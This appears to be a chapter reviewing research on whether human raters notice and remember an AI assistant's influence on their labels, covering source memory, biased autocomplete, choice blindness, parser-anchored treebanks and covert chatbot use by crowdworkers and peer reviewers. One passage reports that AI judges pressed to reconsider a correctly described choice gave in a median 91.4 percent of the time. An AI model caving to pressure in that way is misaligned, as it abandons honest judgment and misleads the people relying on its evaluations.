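Smaller amounts of help may not weaken the sense of authorship. Limerick and colleagues review an experiment by Coyle and others in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding survived mild help but dropped significantly with medium and high levels, although people knew that the help varied. In a similar experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, participants aimed with a joystick. Binding weakened with more computer control when they missed the target, but did not follow that pattern when they hit it. Losing control may weaken the sense of authorship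 less when things turn out well. Raters seldom learn whether a label was right, so it is hard to know which case is closer to theirs.

The kind of partner may matter as well as the amount of help. In a study by Obhi and Hall, also covered in that review, people pressed keys alongside a hidden human or computer partner. Binding occurred with a human partner regardless of who had caused the tone. It did not occur with a computer partner, even when participants knew they had caused the tone themselves.

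Woolford and Suzuki did not find this difference. They had 46 students use motorised handles to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons, working alone, with another student or with a computer. When two partners shared a cursor, it followed the average of their positions, and each could feel the other's pull. The computer picked a button at random and dragged the student's hand toward it. Afterwards the students rated, from −3 to +3, how much they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally. The average rating was 2.6 alone, 0.2 with another student and −2.2 with the computer.

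Average estimates of the delay between the press and the tone, however, did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In human pairs, students who reported more agency gave shorter estimates, and they had usually led the movement. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that the computer pulled so smoothly and regularly that students could predict the press without controlling it.

Binding alone is therefore a doubtful way to find out whether a rater regards a judgment as their own. Asking the rater is more direct. In both the aircraft and the cursor experiments, people reported much less agency when the computer took over, but the computer's part was obvious each time.

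### The three cues in the ibuprofen case

Suppose the assistant in the ibuprofen case displays the verdict "B is better", and the rater clicks B three seconds later. The thought that B is better came just before the click and matches it, so priority and consistency both hold, even though the assistant supplied the thought, much as the headphones supplied the word "swan". Exclusivity depends on how the verdict is displayed. If it appears in a panel marked "AI", the rater can see a rival cause and should feel less like the author than if the same words appeared without a label.

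How much less is hard to predict. The students in "I Spy" also knew that the word came from outside, through their headphones, but they didn't know that their partner was forcing the stop. In the ibuprofen case nobody forces the click, so the AI rivals the rater only as the source of the reason for it. With a critique, the rater could miss even that. If the assistant points out that answer A omits a drug interaction, the rater still has to conclude that B is better, and may remember this last step as the whole judgment. On this reasoning, a critique would leave raters with a stronger sense of authorship than a verdict would, even if both changed the same number of labels.

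Repetition might instead weaken the sense of authorship. Wegner and Wheatley note that people following instructions usually still feel they are acting willingly, but that hypnosis seems to undermine this feeling. They propose that after complying with a series of suggestions, people come to see the hypnotist as the cause of their actions and their own thoughts as an echo. A rater who accepts several hundred suggestions in a shift might likewise stop regarding the labels as their own, while the dataset still records them as human.

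All of this is inference, because most of the experiments concern movements with an effect that follows within seconds, such as a tone or a change of heading, and an opinion that one answer is better than another has no such effect. The laboratory version of facilitated communication comes closest to rating, because its participants answered questions, though mostly questions of fact. A direct test would show or hide the AI label at random and ask raters after each comparison whose judgment they had recorded.

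Automation reduces people's sense of control, yet people readily put their names to text that an AI wrote. Both can be true because someone can claim less credit than before and still claim too much. Berberian and colleagues showed that participants' ratings of their own role fell as the computer did more, but a scale from 0 to 3 has no correct value for each setting, so we can't tell from the ratings whether participants still overestimated their part. Timing may also matter, because those participants rated their role right after a block of trials, whereas people may claim a text much later, when they have forgotten who supplied which part.

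The two findings may also concern different things. Nahmias distinguishes agency, the feeling that a present intention is causing a present movement, from authorship, which can rest on plans made earlier. A person driving home hardly thinks about each turn but still chose to make the drive. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter may feel little control over its sentences and still consider the letter theirs, because they wanted it, requested it and approved it. A rater who read both answers about ibuprofen and pressed "submit" has similar grounds for calling the label their own, even if the assistant decided that B was better.

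## Why people fail to notice or remember the assistant's part

Raters can report an assistant's part in a judgment only if they noticed it at the time and still remember it. Even attentive people can remember an idea and forget where it came from. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a diner who enjoyed a dish and, to have it again, must also remember which restaurant served it. Psychologists call remembering the dish "item memory" and remembering the restaurant "source memory." Source memory is generally harder, and inattention impairs it more.

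### How people infer where a memory came from

The main theory is the source-monitoring framework, which the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. They argue that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because the memory has no tag that names its source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers how a news story sounded but nothing about how it looked, and who will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

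People also use the content of a memory to tell their own ideas from other people's. Memories of one's own thoughts tend to include less sensory detail and more traces of mental work, such as thinking through a plan, according to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*. An idea that someone remembers working on therefore seems like their own. That is usually right, but it can be wrong when they have put a lot of thought into someone else's idea. *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* notes that people also confuse sources more often when the sources are alike.

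Both conditions are common when a rater works with an AI assistant. A critique appears on the same screen as the two answers, in a similar style, and the rater may think hard while checking it.

### Improving someone else's idea

Psychologists studied this kind of mistake, which they call unconscious plagiarism, long before chatbots. In an experiment reported in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), groups of four students took turns suggesting unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Right afterwards, each student wrote down three improvements to half of the group's ideas, imagined another quarter and did nothing with the rest. A week later, 27 of the students tried to list only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

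Students correctly listed an average of 1.41 of their own ideas and wrongly claimed 0.26 of someone else's among the ideas they had left alone. Among an equally large set of ideas they had improved, they correctly listed 2.37 and wrongly claimed about 1.36. Of the ideas students listed as their own, more than a third of the improved ones had therefore come from another student, compared with about 16 percent of those left alone. Imagining an idea helped students remember their own suggestions but did not significantly increase false claims.

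Perfect and Stark tested whether people claim improved ideas because they have adapted them to their own lives. Students improved some ideas for themselves and others for a person aged 65 or over, and they made false claims equally often in both cases. Earlier experiments by Perfect and Stark had ruled out other explanations. People did not make more false claims after imagining an idea that someone else had already improved, or when they believed that judges had rated an idea highly, but they did make more if they had improved the idea more often. The effect also persisted when students were offered money to avoid plagiarism, so they were probably not just being careless.

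These findings fit the theory well. People seem to remember the effort of improving an idea and mistake it for the effort of coming up with the idea. A rater who develops an assistant's suggestion could make the same mistake in good faith.

### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people make this mistake with AI. Their 184 participants each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, and entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each. For half the problems, they had to copy the ideas from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. For the rest, the chatbot was locked. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half.

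About a week later, participants saw those 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, did the same for the sentence itself, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the four ways of working.

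| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source correct (%) | Sentence's source correct (%) | Confidence about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4 | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3 | 89.2 | 78.9 |

Participants had only two options, so their 37.7 percent accuracy was worse than guessing. When the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they credited themselves with the idea 62.3 percent of the time.

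The result is partly due to the test, which showed participants their sentences but not the original keywords. Many probably inferred the idea's source from the sentence. Someone who recognised every sentence's source and assumed the idea had the same one would score 100 percent when the two matched and zero when they didn't. Participants clearly remembered more than the sentence's source, because when they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 92.4 percent of their own ideas but only 62.3 percent of the AI's. Still, this assumption may explain some of their better scores when idea and sentence had the same source, and those scores are part of the reason Zindulka and colleagues recommend consistent ways of working.

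The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. It estimates that participants remembered the source for about 39 percent of the ideas they recognised and 62 percent of the sentences. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences. These figures are averages, and the model did not fully reproduce how answers varied from item to item.

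The experiment had no condition in which another person supplied the ideas, so it can't show that an AI is harder to remember as a source than a colleague. The students Perfect and Stark studied also made similar mistakes about each other.

Confidence was almost no help in finding the errors. Participants were about 10.6 points more confident in correct answers about an idea's source than in wrong ones when both the idea and its sentence were their own. When they had written the sentence about an AI idea, the difference was less than one point and not statistically significant. They also overestimated their overall accuracy, by about 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. More than half said that writing style had helped them decide, a cue that is missing when a rater only clicks A or B.

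### When a rater justifies the assistant's verdict

Suppose the assistant in the ibuprofen case displays "B is better", and the labelling platform asks the rater to explain the choice. The rater writes that B lists the interactions and sends the user to a doctor. The AI supplied the idea and the rater wrote the sentence, the combination that Zindulka and colleagues' participants got wrong most often. The rater has also done something close to what Perfect and Stark asked their students to do.

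Asking raters for a written justification may well make them think before they accept a suggestion. If these experiments carry over to labelling, it would also make them more likely to remember the verdict as their own.

The 37.7 percent is not an estimate for raters, because their task differs in ways that could raise or lower the figure. A rater has read both answers and may have preferred B before the assistant gave its verdict, in which case the rater would be right to claim the choice as their own. Copying keywords from a chat window is also more memorable than agreeing with a message on the screen. A rater might see hundreds of similar verdicts in a week, whereas Zindulka and colleagues' participants had only 40 ideas to keep apart. But if raters were asked seconds after each comparison, they would rely far less on memory.

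### Opinions that shift without people noticing

Better memory would not help raters who never noticed the assistant's influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write short essays on contested questions, some with an autocomplete tool instructed to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and typed "In my view". The tool suggested adding that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

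*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those who used a biased AI autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole effect.

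About 30 percent of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose whether to accept anything. If the result holds, a log of accepted suggestions would miss some of the influence, since these people's essays would appear in it as entirely their own.

The second experiment covered four other topics, including fracking and voting rights for felons. The researchers had measured the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. Participants who wrote with the tool again shifted their opinions toward its side, while those who wrote without it did not. The researchers warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

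Most participants disagreed that the tool had influenced their thinking or arguments, though none could know what they would have thought without it. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. Someone persuaded by a good argument would also call it reasonable. And if half of the participants moved by a whole point and the rest did not move, the average shift would be half a point, and many of those who denied any influence would be right.

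The warnings failed, which suggests that awareness of the bias would not have protected people anyway. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the cause and offered three possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that arguments for the tool's side come to mind more easily. The third resembles the theory that an anchor works by bringing one-sided facts to mind.

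Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help. That way, he said, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine."

### Knowing about the AI and not naming it

People may also know exactly what an AI contributed and not credit it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to publish four postcards from an imagined trip to New York on a website. Each participant wrote one postcard, edited an AI draft of another, chose a third from three AI texts, and received a finished AI text for the fourth. They typed an author's name into an empty field on the site. Later they marked, on a line from "me" to "AI", whom each text should belong to.

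Participants mostly placed the AI-written texts toward the AI's end of the line, but for each of the three kinds of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named an AI as an author. Researchers therefore have to separate whether people regard a text as theirs (felt ownership) from whose name they put on it (declared authorship). Some participants called the AI just a tool, and one worried that the recipient would be offended. Seventeen thought disclosing AI help should not be mandatory.

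In a second study, 96 people each published two finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they chose the author from a list, and 71 named the AI as the author of the AI postcard. In the first study, only seven of 30 had done so for a finished AI postcard. The two studies differed in other ways, but the list probably explains much of the gap, because it showed participants that an AI could count as an author. A developer who surveys raters about AI use could likewise get very different figures depending on whether the form mentions AI.

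Participants in Draxler and colleagues' study risked nothing by naming the AI, but a contractor who could lose the job for using a chatbot has much more reason to hide that they used one.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Developers could miss an assistant's influence even if they ask raters for their reasons and check whether those make sense, because people can give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They talked about differences between the stockings instead.

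In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed and confident explanations for choices they had never made. Researchers call this choice blindness. It is weaker when people already have firmer views. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

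Wu tried the same trick on preference labelling, with 50 online workers who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the comparisons, the worker had to justify the choice on a page that supposedly showed only the selected answer. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labelled it as the worker's choice.

Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. One worker had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

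AI models sorted the justifications by content, with manual checks. Besides the 18 objections, 69 justifications drew on the answer the worker had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". The other 42 drew on the swapped-in answer, so only about a fifth of the swaps led someone to clearly defend the answer they had rejected.

Wu interprets the 69 as a sign that people remembered their choice but could not identify the swap. A simpler explanation is that many of these workers knew what they had just picked and wrote about it without rereading the page. Weak preferences probably also made the swaps easier to miss. Workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs, not much better than chance.

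Some workers may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Twenty of the 50 showed some awareness, including nine who objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which measurements of people's pupils suggested that some participants who didn't object had detected the swap. Wu argues that whether a silent worker noticed doesn't matter for training, because the dataset stores the same label either way. It does matter for quality control, because workers who notice an error and keep quiet might report it if the page had a button for doing so.

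Wu also told fifteen AI judges from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, although one of those nine accepted it 51.7 percent of the time when its first reply had given a choice without reasoning. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pressed the judges to reconsider, the median judge gave in 91.4 percent of the time.

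The human experiment tested secret swaps, not AI advice. A rater with an assistant sees the suggestion before deciding, and nobody lies to them about which answer they picked. The experiment therefore can't show how often such a rater follows the assistant, or whether they know they are doing so. It does show that a fluent justification for a choice is weak evidence that the rater made it.

### How much a rater's answer reveals

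Suppose a developer surveys raters at the end of a project and asks, for each verdict they justified, whether it was their own or the assistant's. Zindulka and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the answers would be. When their participants had written the sentence, they claimed 92.4 percent of their own ideas and 62.3 percent of the AI's. At those rates, if half of the verdicts came from the assistant, a rater who claimed a verdict would be right only about 60 percent of the time. Without a survey, the developer could assume that every verdict was the rater's own and be right 50 percent of the time.

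Raters are more reliable when they credit the assistant with a verdict than when they claim it as their own. Participants attributed 37.7 percent of the AI's ideas to the AI, but only 7.6 percent of their own. On the same assumptions, a rater who credits the assistant would be right about 83 percent of the time. But raters would rarely do so, and the survey would estimate the assistant's share of the verdicts at about 23 percent, less than half the true figure.

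Those numbers come from a different task, after a week's delay. A developer who asks right after each comparison, with the assistant listed as an option, should get better answers, at least from raters with no reason to hide anything. But raters can't report an influence they didn't notice, so a "no" is still weak evidence that the assistant made no difference. If Williams-Ceci and colleagues had relied on participants' own accounts, they would have concluded that the tool had little effect. They found the effect by comparing the opinions of people who had used the tool with those of people who hadn't.

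## What happens to datasets labelled with AI suggestions

The comparison that revealed the autocomplete tool's influence also works for a labelled dataset. If one group labels items from scratch and another corrects a machine's suggestions for the same items, the difference between their labels is the effect of the suggestions. Linguists made such comparisons long before ChatGPT because they needed thousands of sentences with every word labelled and already had software that could draft the labels.

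### Correcting a parser's first draft

The Penn Treebank is the collection of sentences that researchers have used most to train and test English parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammar. In 1993, its makers compared people who corrected automatic part-of-speech tags with people who tagged from scratch. They concluded that correcting was much faster and gave more consistent, higher-quality labels. Makers of similar collections in German, French and Arabic later also started from automatic output.

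Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, suspected that such a draft anchors the person who corrects it. They trained five MIT students for two months, and the students then spent five months labelling essays by learners of English. For each word, the students gave its part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of dependency. In a sentence with the words "you need help", for example, the draft labelled "help" as a verb, and the student changed it to a noun, the object of "need".

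For each of the 360 sentences in the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the five students to different jobs. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that version. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. These two programs perform about equally well but often make different choices. The fifth student judged the results without knowing their origin. Students who corrected a draft didn't know whether it came from a person or a program. They had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its labels, so they couldn't approve a line just by overlooking it.

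This produced three answer keys. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and its type right, scored against each key.

| How the answer key began | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's draft | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's draft | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's draft | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers practically tie on the key that began with a student's draft. Turbo scores 4.3 points higher than RBG on the key that began with Turbo's output, and RBG scores about 3.5 points higher on the key that began with RBG's. A developer using either of the parser-drafted keys to choose between them would have picked the parser that supplied the drafts.

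Turbo's score of 89.16 is also the percentage of its labels that the students left unchanged. Turbo got about 18 of every 100 words wrong by the human-based key, but the students who corrected its draft changed only 11. Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on the other's key than on the human-based one. Presumably the parsers share some labelling tendencies, and students tended to accept the resulting labels in either draft.

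The blind judging suggests that the higher scores did not reflect better labels, as they could have if the drafts had alerted students to things they would have missed. Where the keys differed, judges preferred the human-based label to the Turbo-based one 62 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the type of label, and to the RBG-based one 57 to 61 percent. Most of the damage came from labels that only one parser had proposed. When a student had approved such a label, judges preferred the human-based alternative in 74 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 52 to 58 percent when both parsers had proposed the approved label.

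The judges weren't entirely independent, because all five students had trained together. A judge may have preferred the human-based labels partly because they followed the group's conventions. The human-based labels were anchored too, since the second student saw the first one's version and left about 95 percent of it unchanged. But a preference for the group's conventions should have been just as strong where the parsers agreed, and there the judges' preference for the human-based labels nearly vanished.

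The Penn Treebank result and this one differ only on quality. People who correct the same draft will produce more consistent labels whether the draft is good or bad. Quality should depend on whether the draft is better than what the person would have written alone. Here, the people had months of practice, while the parsers were trained on web text and applied to learners' essays full of mistakes (though the results also held when the mistakes were corrected). With weaker annotators or a stronger parser, the result could easily be reversed.

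### Five raters and a list of suggested labels

Grammatical labelling follows detailed rules, unlike most comparisons in RLHF. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, studies a task closer to those comparisons. Raters recruited on the research platform Prolific read excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five raters labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

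A control group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels for the same excerpt in one of three ways: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or labels already highlighted in the answer form. Raters could ignore the suggestions in all three cases.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 raters applied | 40% | 81–87% |
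| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 applied | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion, and the 38 percent comes from the highlighted labels. The F1 score in the last row runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. The assisted score is for the plain list. GPT-4's labels were identical in both calculations, so the whole rise from 0.47 to 0.79 comes from the change in the answer key. Llama 3.1's suggestions raised its own score from 0.44 to 0.79.

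The averages hide large differences between themes. GPT-4's score for remarks about the future after the pandemic was 0.81 with either key, so the suggestions made little difference where the model and unassisted raters already agreed. For remarks about health education by community organizations, the score rose from 0.20 with the unassisted key to 0.76 with the assisted one. The unassisted majority found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while the majority that saw GPT-4's list found 19, so a health department studying why people got vaccinated would have reached different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

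Raters took about 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to say whether the suggestions were useful. The assisted raters reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, and a developer who relied on these reports would conclude that the assistance had gone well. Results on simple test questions hardly changed, so the raters don't seem to have stopped reading.

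Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI changed very little. They found the suggestions about as helpful and took almost exactly as long, and their labels' overlap with GPT-4's stayed within the same range of 81 to 87 percent. This doesn't prove that raters are indifferent to the source, because many who saw the suggestions without an attribution may have guessed that software had made them.

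Naming the AI as the source of the suggestions could also have changed whose labels the raters thought they were submitting, which Schroeder and colleagues didn't ask about. The films in Wegner and colleagues' experiment changed who got the credit but not the answers, and naming the AI might likewise change raters' sense of authorship without changing any labels.

### Why agreement and scores rise whether or not the labels improve

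Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of reliable labels. That makes sense if the raters judge independently, because people who don't confer are unlikely to keep making the same arbitrary choice. But raters who see the same AI suggestion may also agree because they followed it.

Majority voting can make an assistant's moderate influence look like consensus among raters. Suppose each rater, working alone, would apply a certain label 30 percent of the time. A majority of five would then apply it about 16 percent of the time. If the assistant suggests the label, and each rater has an even chance of accepting it outright and otherwise judges as before, each rater applies the label 65 percent of the time and the majority applies it about 76 percent of the time. The majority's usual verdict has reversed, even though raters still make half of their decisions themselves.

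A model's score against assisted labels has the same defect, since the model helped to produce those labels. Testing a different model doesn't entirely solve this. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, each parser's score rose when the labels were based on the other parser's drafts. In the New York data, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other's labels with a score of 0.62, better than either matched the unassisted raters. Labels made with GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably inflate Llama's score as well.

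The experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels substantially, but it does not show whether the labels became more or less accurate. Unassisted raters had only low to medium agreement with one another, and some of GPT-4's unpopular labels may have been correct readings that hurried workers missed.

To test the quality of the labels, researchers would need a standard that neither the assistant nor the assisted raters helped make. Blind judging, as in the parser experiment, is one way to get it. The New York data included another possible standard, because community workers had written the list of themes and labelled quotes from the same conversations themselves. Comparing both groups of raters' labels with theirs would have come closer to a test of quality.

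*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, recommends a check against such a standard on every new task before assuming that a model beats trained non-experts. The researchers struggled to evaluate people's labels because they didn't know which part of a sentence each person had been reacting to, so they recommend having people mark the exact expression behind a label. Even then, the check assumes that each sentence has a single correct label, which may be false for questions of taste. Where reasonable people disagree, increased agreement may mean that the data have lost a real difference of opinion.

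### Experts and newer models

Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and they leave open whether the suggestions would influence experts less. Direct evidence on experts who correct suggestions from current models is scarce. The students in the parser experiment had far more practice than a typical crowdworker and still changed too little in the drafts.

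*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some idea of where experts would be most vulnerable to AI suggestions. It compares labels from subject-matter experts, attentive non-experts, crowdworkers and several language models. Experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60 percent of the time on texts that divided the models. The experts weren't correcting suggestions, so these figures don't measure how easily a suggestion would sway them. But an expert has little basis for rejecting a suggestion on a text that divides other experts almost evenly, and it would be hard to show afterwards that accepting it was a mistake.

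This fits the parser experiment, in which the worst approved labels were those only one parser had proposed. A single model's suggestion seems most likely to do harm on items where models disagree.

A stronger assistant would improve labels on average if raters accepted its suggestions and those suggestions were usually better than their own answers. But even an excellent model's score would still be hard to interpret if the raters saw its answers before labelling.

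### Chatbots and paid online workers

In those experiments, the researchers knew who had seen suggestions. When workers consult a chatbot on their own, the assisted labels enter the dataset unmarked, and estimates of how many there are vary widely.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had unusually direct evidence. People who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories for an earlier study, and the researchers asked them to share their Prolific records too. This produced usable data from 408 workers on 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent during a task and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1 percent.

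That estimate is better than most, but it could be too low or too high. One of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the model's verdict in 88. Such mistakes can't matter much, because only 1.76 percent of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. A bigger worry is that three-quarters of the workers used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers had no record of those conversations. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably consult it on tasks more often than the average worker does. It's also impossible to confirm from the logs that a worker submitted what the chatbot wrote.

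Although assisted submissions were rare, the logs showed that 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11 percent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. To protect their privacy, another group reported only how many statements in a list were true of them, not which ones. The researchers compared the counts for lists with and without a statement about AI use, and estimated that 14 percent had used it.

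Those answers look much too low. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68 percent of those weekly users had used it on a task, the true figure would be at least 43 percent. The comparison is rough, because the workers with logs had completed an average of more than 1,700 tasks each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. The more private question barely raised the figure, so fear of being caught may not be the main reason for the gap. Many workers may have forgotten asking a chatbot a single question a year earlier, or never thought of it as help.

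Workers used ChatGPT to help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-type answer in 53 percent of the assisted submissions. In 55 percent, they included AI content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions, so it would miss an RLHF comparison completed with a chatbot's help.

Few workers lost pay for using AI. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, compared with 99.7 percent of the rest. Of the assisted submissions that researchers had approved or rejected, 60 had chat logs showing that the study explicitly banned AI, and researchers had approved all 60.

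An average of 1 percent is a poor guide to any particular dataset, because 21 of the 408 workers produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions. A project that happened to hire several of them could have a serious problem while a similar project had none. Workers also used assistance more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and AI training work may fit that description better than a typical survey does.

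### Why other estimates are so much higher

The choice of platform explains some of the spread. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria applied to 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

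Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four participants. The rules flagged one person in 50 in a longer version of the survey and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI. The rate across all three versions was about 3 percent, close to Sehgal and colleagues' result. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 percent of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 may have been the same people using several accounts. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. They would have missed someone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and could have wrongly flagged someone who wrote in a separate editor.

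Earlier estimates of a third or more mostly concern tasks that invite AI use, or count people instead of submissions. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate of 33 to 46 percent, based on a classifier and keystroke records from a task in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised text. In a separate survey, 34 percent of participants said they used language models. Neither figure measures the share of A-or-B choices that came from a chatbot.

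### People paid to train AI models

No comparable estimate exists for the raters who matter most here. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, one of whom said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. According to an internal document, more than ten thousand people worked on such projects. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said that its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarises in Albanian a New Scientist investigation that reached a similar conclusion about people who train leading models. These reports rest largely on what a few people said they had seen, so they can't support a percentage.

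The checks for AI use are weak. The contractors who review others' work look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. Of these signs, only speed could expose a rater who just clicks A or B, and it may not help much, because the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys were no faster than other participants. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers are also told not to reveal what gave a contractor away, since that would help contractors hide their AI use. This is sensible, but the company learns about AI use only from the contractors it catches, who are probably the least careful.

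Preventing raters from using AI doesn't guarantee that they will judge carefully. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4 percent of the responses were useless, including one that answered a question about data policy with "traffic jam". A rater who follows a good assistant may be more useful to a developer than one who clicks at random, as long as the developer can tell from the record which is which.

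### AI in peer review

Experts also use AI assistants in scientific peer review. Reviewers judge long, technical work under time pressure, and a journal or conference records the verdict as theirs. Because reviewers write down their reasons, researchers can run AI-text detectors on the reviews.

*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) gathers several estimates of how much AI-generated text appears in peer reviews. One group fitted a statistical model to whole collections of reviews, rather than classifying each one, and estimated that AI had generated between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text. Another trained a detector on historical data. It flagged almost no reviews as AI-generated before 2022, but by 2025 it flagged about 20 percent at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and about 12 percent at the journal Nature Communications. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated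 that about 21 percent of reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this figure as an industry analysis.

The near-zero rate before 2022 shows that the detector rarely mistook older human reviews for AI text. It is weaker evidence about recent reviews, because people have begun to use words that chatbots favour. Detectors also miss many AI-written reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* describes a biomedical test in which detection tools classified 82.8 percent of them as human.

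*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) acknowledges another limitation. Its classifier learned to recognize AI reviews from the output of a single model with a fixed style of prompt, and it could only label each review as human or AI. The paper's percentages therefore mainly capture reviews that a chatbot wrote and a person barely edited, and they probably understate how many reviewers had some help. On this evidence, a fifth is a plausible estimate for the share of ICLR reviews that are mostly chatbot prose, but the share that had any AI help is much less certain.

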